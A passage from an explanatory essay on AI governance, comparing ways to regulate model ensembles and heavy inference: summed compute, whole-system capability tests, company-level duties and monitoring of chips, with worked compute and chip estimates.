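A regulator could instead add up the compute of every model in a service, as Epoch AI does for its database. The ten-model service would then count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold but well above a lowered one. This would stop companies from avoiding a rule by splitting one large model into several small ones. But it would treat a harmless chatbot as a frontier system if its router occasionally called GPT-5, and a company's total would change whenever it added or dropped a model.

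Counting inference compute directly would be even harder, because a model has one training total but its inference total differs for every user and question. Ord points out in the February version of his argument that such a rule would regulate what people do with a model instead of the model itself.

### Tests of whole systems

Regulators who care about what a system can do could test it. A test of the ten-model service would cover the service as customers use it, with its router, voting and full inference budget. Testing would also catch a frontier model that needed little training compute. It is the only remedy that addresses ensembles, heavy inference and better algorithms at once.

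The European Commission can already designate a model because of its capabilities, and Ord notes that under the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, developers are supposed to take inference compute into account. Designation applies to models, though, so it fits poorly with a service whose ability comes from combining ten of them. Ord says California's law would not allow regulators to use capability thresholds. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 shows that a government can also act on a model's abilities without a compute threshold.

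Tests cost much more than counting FLOP, and the results depend on how hard the tester tries. AISI's cyber tests showed how much a larger token budget can improve performance, so a regulator who tested with a small budget would badly underestimate what a determined user could do. Pools are even harder to test because ten models can form 1,023 different pools, which can also vary in how the models vote and which one writes the final answer.

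Deciding which systems to test requires another filter. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, and mention the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. A user threshold would cover the ten-model service if it became popular, but would give the regulator no reason to test the same ten models if a small group ran them privately.

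### Rules for companies

Regulators could also impose duties on companies. Ord cites a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan to do this, and thinks it could help with powerful models that companies use only internally. A covered company would have to explain how it manages the risks from all its AI work. For Anthropic, that would include Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations as well as those trained with more.

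The American laws apply to a company only if it trains a model above the compute threshold. New York adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the $500 million revenue test by splitting itself into subsidiaries, but the state has no similar rule for the compute of separate models.

A rule based on revenue alone would cover the ten-model service only if a large company ran it. That is a serious gap, because even a start-up can afford to combine existing models. If ten small companies had trained the models and released them openly, there might be no large company involved. The rule would also need some measure of AI activity, because a bank or a supermarket chain could meet the revenue test without doing anything risky with AI. Spending on AI research or on chips would be an obvious choice, and either would bring compute back into the definition.

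### Monitoring the hardware

Since inference needs chips, a government could monitor or limit chips instead. Heim and Koessler note that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, required companies to report computing clusters above a certain capacity. A company could use such a cluster for training or inference, so such a rule doesn't need to distinguish between them.

Ord thinks this approach will become less effective as inference becomes more important. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, while inference can be spread over many sites and providers. Inference is therefore harder to detect by watching large data centres or checking the customers of a few cloud companies, and harder to restrict with export controls on chips.

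Whether such monitoring could detect the ten-model service depends partly on the size of its models. If each model has 87 billion parameters and writes a thousand tokens, one question takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the service handled the 100 billion tokens a day that OpenAI once did, with all ten models answering every question, it would need about 6,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed, and more in practice. A regulator could probably find that many chips if they were in one place. With the four-billion-parameter models, the service would need only about 300.

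A private user would be almost impossible to find this way. Even running all ten of the larger models a thousand times each on a question would take about an hour and a half on one A100 at full speed, though the user would need a few more chips to hold the models in memory. Rules strict enough to cover this use would also cover many small businesses and university departments. Hardware limits could still reduce how many people use a powerful system at once, which matters for its effect on the economy and for some kinds of large-scale misuse. They offer little protection against someone who needs only a few answers, which is the case where Ord's argument is strongest.
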